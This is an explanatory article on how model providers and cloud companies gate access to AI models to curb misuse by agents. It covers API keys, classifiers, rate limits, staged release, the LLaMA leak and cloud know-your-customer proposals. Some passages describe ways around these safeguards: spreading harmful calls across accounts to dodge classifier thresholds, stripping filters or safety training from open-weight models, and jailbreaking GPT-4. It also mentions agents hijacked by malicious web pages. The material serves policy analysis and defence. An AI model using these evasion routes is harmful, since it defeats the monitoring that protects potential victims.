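# Restricting access to powerful AI models at the provider as a defence against misuse of AI agents

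## What gating inference means, and why agents depend on it

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task with little human direction by repeatedly calling a language model and acting through tools such as a web browser or a command line. For most agents, the model runs in a data centre, on computers that neither the agent's user nor its maker controls, and the agent sends it requests one at a time over the internet. The company that runs the model can therefore refuse a request, slow it down, pass it to a weaker model or close the account behind it. Upstream gating means that this company, or the one that rents out the computers, restricts who can use a model, for what, or how much. It is distinct from restrictions placed on the agent itself or on whatever the agent acts on.

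Gating inference relies on the difference between a model's weights and inference. The weights are the numbers produced by training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Inference means running the model, which uses the weights to compute an output from input text. A provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic keeps the weights and sells inference, usually through an API, an interface that other programs can call. Each customer's program sends a secret string, called an API key, that identifies the account. Customers receive only outputs, so they need the provider's cooperation for each new one.

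### One step of an agent's work

An agent needs many outputs from its model. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the loop that produces them. The developer's program sends the model the task, a list of tools and the input format for each. The model's reply may include a structured request to use a tool, for instance to read a file or query a database. The model "never runs anything on its own", so the program runs the tool, then sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's result. The loop repeats until a reply has a status other than a tool request, such as a finished answer, a length limit or a refusal. The small coding agent in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) uses the same loop, with a cap on the number of rounds and a memory of earlier results that the program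 includes in each call.

An agent that takes 200 steps to finish a task sends the provider 200 requests, and the provider can refuse any of them. Each request includes the history of the task, so the provider can read the goal, the actions so far and their results. However, the model receives only a description of each tool and the tool's results, not its code, so the provider has to trust that the description is accurate.

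Few agent makers could do without this arrangement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all relied on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. It warns that this creates single points of failure, which also make the arrangement attractive to anyone trying to stop misuse. The sample makes the case for gating look somewhat stronger than it is, because it included only finished public products with a large following or a prominent company behind them. A program that a criminal group wrote for its own use could not appear. Nine of the 30 agents also let the user choose among providers, so they can switch to another model if they lose access to one.

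An open-source agent can still depend on a model provider. Many users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, ran it on flat-rate Claude subscriptions. On 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped allowing this, and some users faced costs up to 50 times higher, as The Next Web (2026) reported. In May it let subscriptions cover outside agents again, but through a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Anthropic made these changes because of computing costs, not misuse, and did not need to change OpenClaw's code to make them.

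### Who handles a request

Suppose a small security firm runs an agent to look for outdated software on a client's website. The agent's program has fetched the front page and needs the model to choose the next step. It sends the page and the task history to a reseller, from which the firm buys model access. The reseller uses its own account to forward the request to the model provider. The provider checks the reseller's key, screens the text and runs the model, perhaps on computers rented from a compute provider, which may in turn lease the chips from another company. The reply returns by the same route, and the agent's program carries out the proposed action by visiting the client's website again.

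| Party | What it can normally observe | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Who buys or leases the hardware | Refuse the sale or lease |
| Compute provider | The customer, the machines and how heavily they run | Check the customer's identity; end the rental |
| Model provider | The account and the text of each request and reply | Apply any of the six gates described below |
| Reseller or application | Its own end users and what they send | Verify, limit or ban an end user |
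| Agent's operator | Everything the agent does | Set permissions on the agent's tools |
| Target | The traffic that arrives | Block it |

Upstream gating covers the top four rows. The rows overlap. Amazon and Google rent out computers and also resell other companies' models, so a single request can go through two sets of checks. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that Google screens for child abuse material in images sent to Anthropic's models on its cloud, separately from Anthropic's own filters.

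Gating is weakest when access is resold, because a model provider that serves an application with a million users may know only the application. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call the general difficulty a many-hands problem, and argue that agents widen the gaps in what model providers, system builders and deployers know about one another. The usual remedy is to label each end user's requests. OpenAI invites applications to do this with a stable code for each user, called a "safety identifier". Applications have an incentive to take part because, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious traffic without the codes can lead OpenAI to suspend the whole organisation's access for a time. With the codes, OpenAI can cut off just the one user, after warnings and human review. Resellers can pass the codes along, as Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*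 describes for requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. However, each application creates its own codes, so a provider usually can't tell from them that the same person is using two applications.

### Six kinds of gate

Gating by identity means checking who the customer is. In April 2025 OpenAI began checking identity documents for organisations that use its API. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) compared this with the "know your customer" checks that cryptocurrency firms run against money laundering. One of the analysts pointed out that the check covers the organisation but not the individuals who use its account.

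A content gate checks the request or the reply, normally with a safety classifier, a separate AI system that scores text for danger. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a mild form. When the company suspects a user of breaking its policies, it may hold back the reply while further checks run, and if they fail, the user sees no text. Content gates don't require knowing who the customer is, but they must distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones in the same words. This is hard in dual-use fields like security testing, where attackers and defenders look for the same flaws.

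Under gating by capability, the provider decides which model answers a request. In OpenAI's programme for vetted security workers, access depends on what OpenAI has approved for a project, not just on the model name in the request, so the same general name can lead to different models. Some providers also use a fallback, sending a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it.

The bluntest way to restrict access is to limit how many requests a customer can make. According to Ansari, who worked from provider documentation of May 2026, Anthropic allowed customers on its lowest paid tier 50 requests a minute and those on its highest standard tier 4,000. A few dozen agents working in parallel would immediately hit the lower limit, which a person typing questions would never notice. Such limits are useful when nobody knows whom to ban. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early proposal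 for how developers should respond to incidents, describes a hypothetical case in which unknown people use a worldwide network of agents to steal trade secrets about computer chips. The developer responds by capping prompts per hour for everyone except customers it had listed beforehand, such as emergency services.

Location gates restrict access based on where a request comes from. OpenAI, for example, requires customers of its free API tier to be in a country on its list. Its gate for the GPT-6 Cyber model is narrower: a project must first register the network addresses its requests will come from, so a key alone is of little use elsewhere. Some providers also let customers choose the region where inference runs, but this is mostly for data protection and does little to identify who is making the request.

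Finally, a provider can withhold the model altogether, by never releasing it or by withdrawing it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours over toxic output. *Deployment Corrections* notes that no businesses depended on Tay yet, and that companies may become less willing to withdraw a model once many do. OpenAI's notice to Cursor, a coding tool, shows how many users a single cutoff can affect. The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI planned to end Cursor's access on 12 November because it did not trust Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, to keep to its terms. The blog put the number of paying users at about a million. It also mentioned that users could get around the cutoff by connecting Cursor to OpenAI with their own keys. Closing an application's account therefore does not stop its customers from using the model this way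 unless the provider blocks that too.

The boundaries between these gates are a matter of convenience. *Deployment Corrections* sorted much the same tools under five headings in 2023 and counted output filters as limits on capability. Most of the gates are also ordinary commercial tools that companies built at least partly for billing and capacity planning. Ansari found identity checks, filters, regional limits and rate limits in use at all four providers whose documentation he examined.

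Gating inference is different from setting permissions on an agent's tools, which a business does for itself. Staufer and colleagues found coding agents that ask for confirmation before they edit files or run commands, and browser agents that stop only at risky steps such as logins and payments. These controls protect a well-meaning operator from an agent that makes mistakes or that a malicious web page has hijacked, but an operator who intends harm will switch them off. OpenAI distinguishes the two in its documentation, warning approved security customers that their special access "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope". The distinction is less clear when the provider runs the tool itself, as Anthropic does with web search and some code execution, because the provider can then refuse to carry out the action as well as to give advice.

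### Why repeated calls matter

An agent needs access to its model at every step of a task. If the provider revokes its key partway through, the agent stops with only part of the work done, and the operator has to find another key or another model. Cutting off a chatbot user who has already received a dangerous answer doesn't take that answer back. Malware that calls a commercial model while it runs depends on access in the same way as an agent, and it must carry a key that the provider can revoke. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* describes how the research group SentinelLabs hunted for such malware by searching for these keys. The search found more than 7,000 samples, but most were harmless software whose developers had leaked a key by accident.

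A weak classifier can also catch an agent that makes many harmful calls. A classifier that flags each harmful call with a probability of 0.5%, independently of the others, misses 199 out of 200 on average, so it is almost useless against single questions. But if an agent makes 1,000 harmful calls from one account, the chance that none is flagged is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%. The classifier therefore has about a 99% chance of flagging the account at least once.

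Splitting the same work over 20 accounts of 50 calls each lowers the chance of a flag on any one account to 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. Across all 20 accounts, the classifier still raises five flags on average, and the chance of at least one is still 99%. But the flags now fall on four or five accounts, and if the provider bans those, about fifteen keep working.

Providers seldom ban a customer over a single flag, because honest customers get flagged too. If the classifier wrongly flags one innocent call in 1,000, an honest customer who makes 1,000 calls has a 63% chance of at least one flag. For GPT-5, OpenAI warns an organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk levels, and stops its access if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. Suppose a provider acts on the third flag. The honest customer's risk drops to 8%, and the operator with one account still gets caught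 88% of the time. But waiting for the third flag makes it effective to split the work across accounts. With 20 accounts, the chance that even one of them collects three flags is only about 4%.

A provider can undo this by linking the 20 accounts through payment details, identity documents or similar behaviour. It can then add up their flags, which brings it back to 88%, and close all of them. That is why OpenAI tells application makers that blocking a user works only if they also keep that user from opening a new account. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also says that one common type of classifier is prone to fail when people break a harmful task into innocent-looking parts or spread it over several accounts.

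These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that calls are independent, which is probably false. An agent's calls resemble one another, so a classifier that misses one request of a certain kind will tend to miss the next. In the extreme case, the classifier flags either every call in a task or none. If it flags 0.5% of tasks, a thousand calls are no easier to catch than one. Detection can also be better than independence would imply, because an agent sends its history along with its calls, and a monitor that reads the whole sequence may recognise an attack in which no single step looks wrong. How much repetition helps therefore has to be measured for a given classifier and kind of misuse. It also depends on how much history the provider keeps. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Some customers have an agreement under which OpenAI stores nothing,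 and for them it adds checks on each individual request.

### When the operator holds the weights

All of this depends on a provider running the model. If the operator has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can copy and run, the loop works the same way, but the requests go to the operator's own machine. There is no key to revoke, and nobody else keeps a log. Ansari rates most inference-stage controls as already deployable at commercial providers, but finds that a model running on a private computer leaves no shared means of monitoring.

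Safeguards distributed with a model are not reliable either. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a GPT-4-era guide for policymakers, observes that users of a downloaded model can often disable its filters by changing a few lines of code. It also cites a study that reversed the safety training of several of Meta's open-weight Llama models for under $200.

Large models need more hardware than most people own, so an operator may rent machines to run the weights. The compute provider can then check who the customer is and end the rental. It can see that the machines are busy, but normally not what the agent is doing with them. An operator may also buy inference on an open-weight model from a company that hosts it. The host can apply every gate in this section, but its customers can move to a less strict host that offers the same model. If the operator owns the hardware, Ansari names control of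 the chips themselves as the fallback.

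## 2019 to 2024: staged release, access through an API and the dispute over openness

Until 2019, AI researchers usually published the models they trained. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a page or more of coherent text, but withheld the full model's weights. That model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI published a paper, code for generating text and a version of the model less than a tenth of the full size.

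OpenAI called its decision to withhold GPT-2's weights an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could reproduce the model. It expected the decision only to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

### GPT-2's nine months

The February version had 124 million parameters. OpenAI released one with 355 million in May 2019, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. It gave selected partners the larger versions early so they could study misuse before each public release.

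In August OpenAI reported a Cornell University study in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure doesn't describe raw output. In a later Cornell survey, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the 774-million version 6.72. OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, another partner, got GPT-2 to produce propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen text.

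OpenAI also built a detector, which recognised about 95% of the full model's text. The company considered this too low to rely on alone and estimated that a working system would need 99.9% or more. Suppose one post in 100 is machine-written and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. Out of 10,000 posts, it flags 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five flags in six are wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, fewer than one flag in ten would be wrong.

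When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company had found discussions of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code written for the purpose and no actual cases. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that staged release worked, because people who downloaded a version did not have to tell OpenAI how they used it, and the model may have been too unreliable to be useful to spammers. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as text generators improved. That August, MIT Technology Review reported that the company considered staged release and research partnerships worth repeating.

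The time OpenAI could gain by delaying GPT-2's full release depended on the cost of copying the model. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that training a copy on 80 rented graphics chips for a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Buying eight chips and training for ten months would cost about $20,000. He expected it to take at least a couple of months before anyone succeeded. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had yet published a model of the full size. The delay outlasted the technical obstacle because other groups chose to cooperate, and some developers, including Hugging Face, had explicitly adopted a similar staged approach. That autumn some developers released larger models, and OpenAI kept to its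 schedule mainly to complete its test of staged release.

Howard also worried that the delay would stop small organisations, which a price of $100,000 would deter, but not a foreign state planning a disinformation campaign. Howard thought the best defence was for the wider community to have the same tools, but reached no verdict on whether to release the model, because releasing it would bring malicious use sooner and withholding it would leave people with fewer defences and less understanding.

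One weakness of the partnerships was that OpenAI chose the partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of the field, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose them instead. It suggested that auditors would then have less reason to fear losing early access if they shared unflattering results.

### GPT-3 stays on OpenAI's computers

In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a far more capable model than GPT-2, only through an API. Developers had to request a place in a private beta, and OpenAI reviewed each application built on the model before it could go live. The reviewers asked who the end users were, how open-ended the application was and how its makers would deal with misuse. OpenAI (2020) saw the most danger in applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. It suggested limiting the length and topic of the output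 or having a person check it. It said it would end access if the API was used for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

OpenAI gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: sales would pay for its research, few organisations could afford to run so large a model themselves, and an API would let it respond to misuse it had not foreseen. The option it considered safest was also the profitable one, so the decision doesn't show how much safety mattered to the company.

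By March 2021 tens of thousands of developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 applications, which produced 4.5 billion words a day, according to VentureBeat. That November OpenAI dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries, citing better safeguards such as a free content filter. It could still review applications before launch. OpenAI (2021) also banned whole categories of content, including malware, political campaigning and spam. It banned adult content because its system could not reliably separate harmful uses from acceptable ones, so some legitimate users were excluded too. Without the waiting list, OpenAI had to rely more on monitoring what customers did after signing up.

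### Structured access

Toby Shevlane (2022) named this kind of arrangement "structured access" and developed a theory of it. Debates about publication had treated an AI model as information that a developer either shares or keeps. Shevlane pointed out that a model is also a tool, which people can use without holding a copy. The developer can design how users interact with the model to prevent harmful use, and to stop them from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing it.

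A developer that offers a model through an API can control how customers use it by enforcing rules. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3, for example, prohibited targeted political advertising, and OpenAI could monitor customers and cut off those who broke the rules. Keeping the weights also lets the developer control how customers modify the model. A customer may be able to fine-tune GPT-3 through the API, but only in the ways that OpenAI offers, and can't retrain a private copy to ignore the rules.

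The developer can also withdraw the model or narrow what people may do with it. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* bases the argument for this on the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are apparent, it is too late to reverse them. OpenAI could pause between stages of GPT-2's release but could not take back a version it had released, whereas with GPT-3 it could wait for evidence of harm and then act.

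Shevlane acknowledged that OpenAI alone decided which applications of GPT-3 to permit, and suggested that a neutral third party could make these decisions, or that governments could rule out some uses. Restricted access was also a problem for research, although outsiders had already used the ordinary API to test GPT-3's truthfulness and biases, since such studies need only questions and answers. In 2020 OpenAI's academic programme had tens of thousands of applicants but was starting with a very small number of researchers, with priority for work on fairness and representation.

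Some research also needs more than a model's outputs. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published safety research and interviewed researchers about the access they needed. Most evaluations of a model's capabilities required only sending it many prompts, preferably after fine-tuning it. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its outputs, often required inspecting and changing the model's internal computations. Researchers studying how abilities emerge with size needed the largest models or families of related ones. Some researchers had dropped projects because they could not get access. Others could observe a behaviour but not explain it, because the developer had not disclosed how it had trained the model.

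Bucknall and Trager recommended research APIs that would let trusted researchers fine-tune a model, see the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and use old versions, which would stay available so that others could repeat an experiment. Shevlane had proposed that researchers send code to the developer, which would run it on the model and return the results, much as some researchers analyse private health records. The difficulty is revealing enough about a model's internals for good research without helping an attacker steal it.

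Providers were slow to solve the problem of limited access for outside auditors and researchers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors need to do more than query a model from outside. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) likewise found existing APIs too shallow and inflexible for much important research. The problem was still under discussion in January 2026, when *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* set out options for giving evaluators deeper access, more information and more time.

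### A scale of release options

By 2023 developers had tried many ways of releasing models that fell between secrecy and full publication. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) placed them on a scale of six levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over time | GPT-2 in 2019 |
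| Hosted | A website or chat interface | ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | Access for programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

More open release makes audits and community research easier but misuse harder to control. Solaiman treated the question of who gets access separately, because a developer can restrict either a hosted model or a download to approved people. The developer can later revoke access to a hosted model, but an approved researcher who has downloaded the weights can pass them to a colleague, and the developer may never find out. Solaiman therefore called gated downloads unreliable, though still a barrier to sharing. Gating had already failed in 2022, when the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after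 its makers first offered hosted access.

Solaiman also found that large companies had increasingly closed their language models since GPT-2, while models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open. Groups founded to promote openness released their models. EleutherAI, a decentralised collective, published GPT-Neo and GPT-J along with their training data, and more than 1,000 researchers built BLOOM. A spammer whom OpenAI denied access to GPT-3 could therefore get another language model, though usually a weaker one.

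### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried a gated download in February 2023 with LLaMA, a set of four models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented the release as a way for researchers without much computing power to study such models. To prevent misuse, Meta allowed only noncommercial research and approved applicants case by case (SiliconANGLE, 2023). A week after the announcement, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread over file-sharing networks. The largest version performed about as well as GPT-3 or better in benchmark tests, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta stood by its release strategy. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now in "the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the public but available to any malicious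 actor who looked for it.

In June the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley demanded an explanation from Meta. In their US Senate letter (2023), they complained that LLaMA would write a note asking someone for money while pretending to be their son, a request that ChatGPT refused. They asked whether Meta had considered offering an API instead. They gave little evidence of actual harm. Their examples included people using LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and a Stanford chatbot based on LLaMA that its makers took down because it gave false and troubling answers. Experts whom VentureBeat consulted saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI.

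The leak showed that an identity check before a download achieves little if there are no controls afterwards. It did not test structured access, because Meta had given the weights to everyone it approved. The leak also did not persuade Meta to close its models, and in July 2023 the company released a successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that also covered most businesses.

### The dispute over open weights

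Advocates of restriction argue that misuse is hard to predict. A provider can still act when it discovers a problem, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies or keep their safeguards in place. Advocates of restriction therefore conclude that a model that could help someone do severe and lasting harm should stay with a provider. Advocates of openness generally do not dispute that release is irreversible or that users can remove safeguards, but they question whether existing models are that dangerous and whether providers' safeguards are good enough to make a difference.

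The safeguards of the time were unreliable. Clifford notes that OpenAI reduced GPT-4's rule-breaking responses by 82%, but that users found ways past its safeguards within 24 hours of release, despite six months of safety work. Monitoring gave providers a second chance to stop misuse. OpenAI (2024) described how it and Microsoft detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had held the weights. This is the best evidence from the period that keeping weights private helped against attackers, though it comes from a company that sells access. It shows that OpenAI could find and remove these users, but not that they then gave up or did less damage by other means.

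Supporters of openness argue first that it allows outside scrutiny. The senators themselves conceded that many experts believe open access exposes flaws to a larger community that can fix them, and that full access to a model allows research that is harder on a closed system. Research APIs allow some of this scrutiny, but the provider still chooses the researchers and the questions they can investigate.

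Solaiman made a broader argument about power, warning that if a few wealthy companies control the strongest models, they also shape the direction of the field and export their values to the rest of the world. The senators added that centralisation could entrench incumbents and stifle competition. Open weights also let people adapt a model to languages or needs that its maker has no commercial reason to serve. OpenAI had argued in 2020 that an API spreads access more widely, since few small businesses could afford to run GPT-3. An API addresses that cost, but its customers still depend on the provider's permission.

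Privacy and local control are harder for a provider to offer. To monitor for misuse, a provider has to inspect what customers send. Clifford describes ways to limit this, such as reporting only general patterns, but the text still passes through the provider's computers. A hospital or law firm that runs a model itself can keep its records in-house. It can also alter the model, and no provider can retire the version it relies on. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that open weights had helped academic research on models' internals and let people run models on their own devices.

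*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued for pursuing the goals of open-sourcing by other means when a model is highly capable. Several of the proposals above fit this approach, including research APIs for scrutiny and a neutral board to decide on access. Providers can also give defenders a model before the public gets it. OpenAI suggested this for operators of critical infrastructure in 2024, two years before providers began giving their strongest cyber models to vetted users. These substitutes work best for scrutiny and defence, but none of them gives users a model that works without the provider's consent.

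### The marginal-risk test

How dangerous a release is depends partly on what people can already do without it. A model that writes phishing emails adds little risk if criminals can already write them as well and as cheaply. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning how much they increase harm from intentional misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search.

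*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the six steps of the test:

1. Specify the threat, such as a particular kind of scam.
2. Assess the existing risk without open models.
3. Assess the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of how much the open weights add.
5. Assess how hard it is to defend against the addition.
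6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

OpenAI had reasoned similarly about GPT-2 in May 2019, when it released the 355-million-parameter version partly because many others could already train a comparable model.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to earlier studies of disinformation, biosecurity, cybersecurity, scams and non-consensual intimate images, they found that most had not clearly measured marginal risk. They considered the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities low, because society had experience with earlier tools of this kind. In the other areas they mainly found a lack of evidence, which does not show that a model is safe. They expected the answer to change as models and defences improved, so their conclusions apply to the models of early 2024. OpenAI also applied the idea to a closed model, concluding from a study that GPT-4 posed no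 significant marginal risk for the creation of biological threats. OpenAI argued that testers of open-weight models should also fine-tune them as a malicious user might, because tests of the published version may understate what a model can do once modified.

Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, and each model makes a certain crime 5% more common than it was after the previous release. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but together they have increased the crime by 63%. Measuring against a fixed baseline would show the total, but not whether the tenth developer would do much good by withholding its own model. Similarly, an open release adds little risk compared with closed models if their providers' safeguards are poor, and more as those safeguards improve.

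In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the US president, considered whether the government should restrict open-weight models. It asked for public comments early in the year, and in July it advised the government to monitor these models but not to restrict them for the time being. Developers therefore remained free to choose whether to publish their weights, and competition soon pushed even OpenAI towards openness. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, had narrowed OpenAI's lead. He also said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing. Fortune (2025) quoted the remark that April, when OpenAI was planning an open-weight model.

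## 2023 to 2026: proposals to check customers at the cloud

Running a downloaded open-weight model requires a capable computer, and training a model requires far more computing power. Most AI developers rent this hardware from cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. In 2023, US cloud companies did not have to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced AI chips. US export controls introduced in October 2022 stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could legally rent the same chips over the internet.

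*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government address both gaps by requiring compute providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks like those of banks. Microsoft had already called for something similar. Egan and Heim mainly wanted the government to know who was training the most powerful models, and they left inference out of scope.

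### Egan and Heim's scheme

The checks would apply only to customers whose total computation crossed a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested setting the threshold at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million, so that the checks would cover only a handful of models at first. The government would review the threshold as training became more efficient. Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they can work out a customer's total without looking at their data.

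President Biden's executive order on AI set a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach it after running constantly for about 290 days. The provider would get warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would end access at 100% if the customer had not passed the check. Egan and Heim expected few surprises, because an order for thousands of chips usually goes through a sales team.

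The provider would collect the company's registration details and the names of its directors. It would also identify everyone who controlled the company or owned at least 25% of it, and record their dates of birth, nationalities and government ID numbers. The customer would state what the computing was for and name anyone subletting it. The provider would check these details against government registries and keep a record of each request it granted or refused. It would also watch for changes, such as signs that a customer was training models after saying it would only run them.

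Providers would report customers who fitted a "high-risk" profile to a new unit in the US Department of Commerce. The profile might include being on the Entity List, which names organisations that US exporters may not freely supply. It might also include strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for much more computing power than leading models normally need. The government could then order the provider to pause or end the customer's service.

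Bank reporting rules show how such checks can fail. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Bank customers also learned to split large cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, which is called structuring. An AI developer could similarly divide a project among several accounts or cloud companies. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information to catch this, possibly through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. They noted that US antitrust law might restrict this sharing.

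In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) preferred checks to a ban on Chinese cloud customers because an exporter can't recall a chip or see who ends up using it, while a cloud company can end a rental at any time. This is Shevlane's argument for structured access, applied to hardware instead of models. Heim and Egan argued that if the US kept Chinese customers on its clouds, it could monitor how much computing they used and cut them off once a serious danger appeared. A ban would end that monitoring and push them to build their own computing capacity.

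### Four roles for compute providers

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues extended the idea to four roles for compute providers. They compared these providers to airlines, which governments require to keep passenger records, verify identities and sometimes refuse boarding.

| Role | What the compute provider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects the models and data on its computers | Helps stop thieves from copying a model's weights |
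| Record keeper | Keeps general records of who uses how much | Helps investigators trace an AI system after an incident |
| Verifier | Checks identities and some facts about the customer's work | Confirms that a developer reported a large training run |
| Enforcer | Limits or ends service | Shuts down an AI system that spreads like a computer worm |

Only the enforcer can stop an agent already running on rented machines, and it relies on the record keeper and the verifier to identify which customer to cut off. The securer guards against theft of model weights, which would put a copy outside the model provider's access restrictions.

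Heim and colleagues defined compute providers as companies that rent out hardware for customers to use as they like. They excluded services that offer ready-made models, though they thought the same roles might help if governments chose to regulate those services. The scheme therefore does not cover an agent that calls a commercial model through an API, which leaves any identity check to the model provider.

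### Telling training from inference

Cloud providers promise their customers confidentiality, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. But providers still know which chips a customer ordered, how the chips are connected and how long they ran. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could probably use this information to recognise large training runs and measure how much computing power the runs used.

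Cloud providers should be able to distinguish training from inference because the two use hardware differently. In a large training run, thousands of chips each process part of the data, then combine their results before starting the next step. They need very fast connections to one another and usually run near full load for weeks. Inference consists of many small jobs. One or a few servers can answer a request without waiting for the rest of the data centre, and the load varies with demand. A tightly connected cluster of 5,000 chips under constant load therefore suggests training, while 625 separate eight-chip servers that are busy by day and quiet at night suggest a service with human users.

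The method is uncertain. Egan and Heim admitted that providers can't always tell what customers are doing, and left the use of network traffic patterns to future research. Heim and colleagues listed resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems. Training and inference also overlap, because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks, which is inference, and learn from the successes.

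Even with a perfect method, a provider could identify only the type of work a server was doing. A server running an agent that breaks into hospitals looks much like one running an agent that answers customers' emails. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that providers couldn't check finer details, such as the training data, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

### What became law

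The US plan for identity checks at cloud companies began as a response to hacking. In January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia had used cloud services in the SolarWinds breach, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for verifying foreign customers. The work stalled early in the Biden administration after industry objected, according to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024). Biden's 2023 order revived the work and added a requirement that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models.

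In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed rules that would require cloud companies and their resellers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, telephone number and IP addresses, and to identify the account's real owners. If a foreign customer planned to train a large model, the company would have to report the expected computing power, the dates and the customer's security practices. Commerce could also require a provider to close a malicious actor's account or refuse to open one.

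The identity checks in this proposal would have been more useful against misuse of agents than Egan and Heim's scheme, because they applied however little computing a customer used. A foreign criminal renting one server would have had to give a name, though it might have been false. Commerce took comments until 29 April 2024 and hoped to finish the rule by the end of that year, but it does not appear to have issued a final version. Trump has since revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the training reports.

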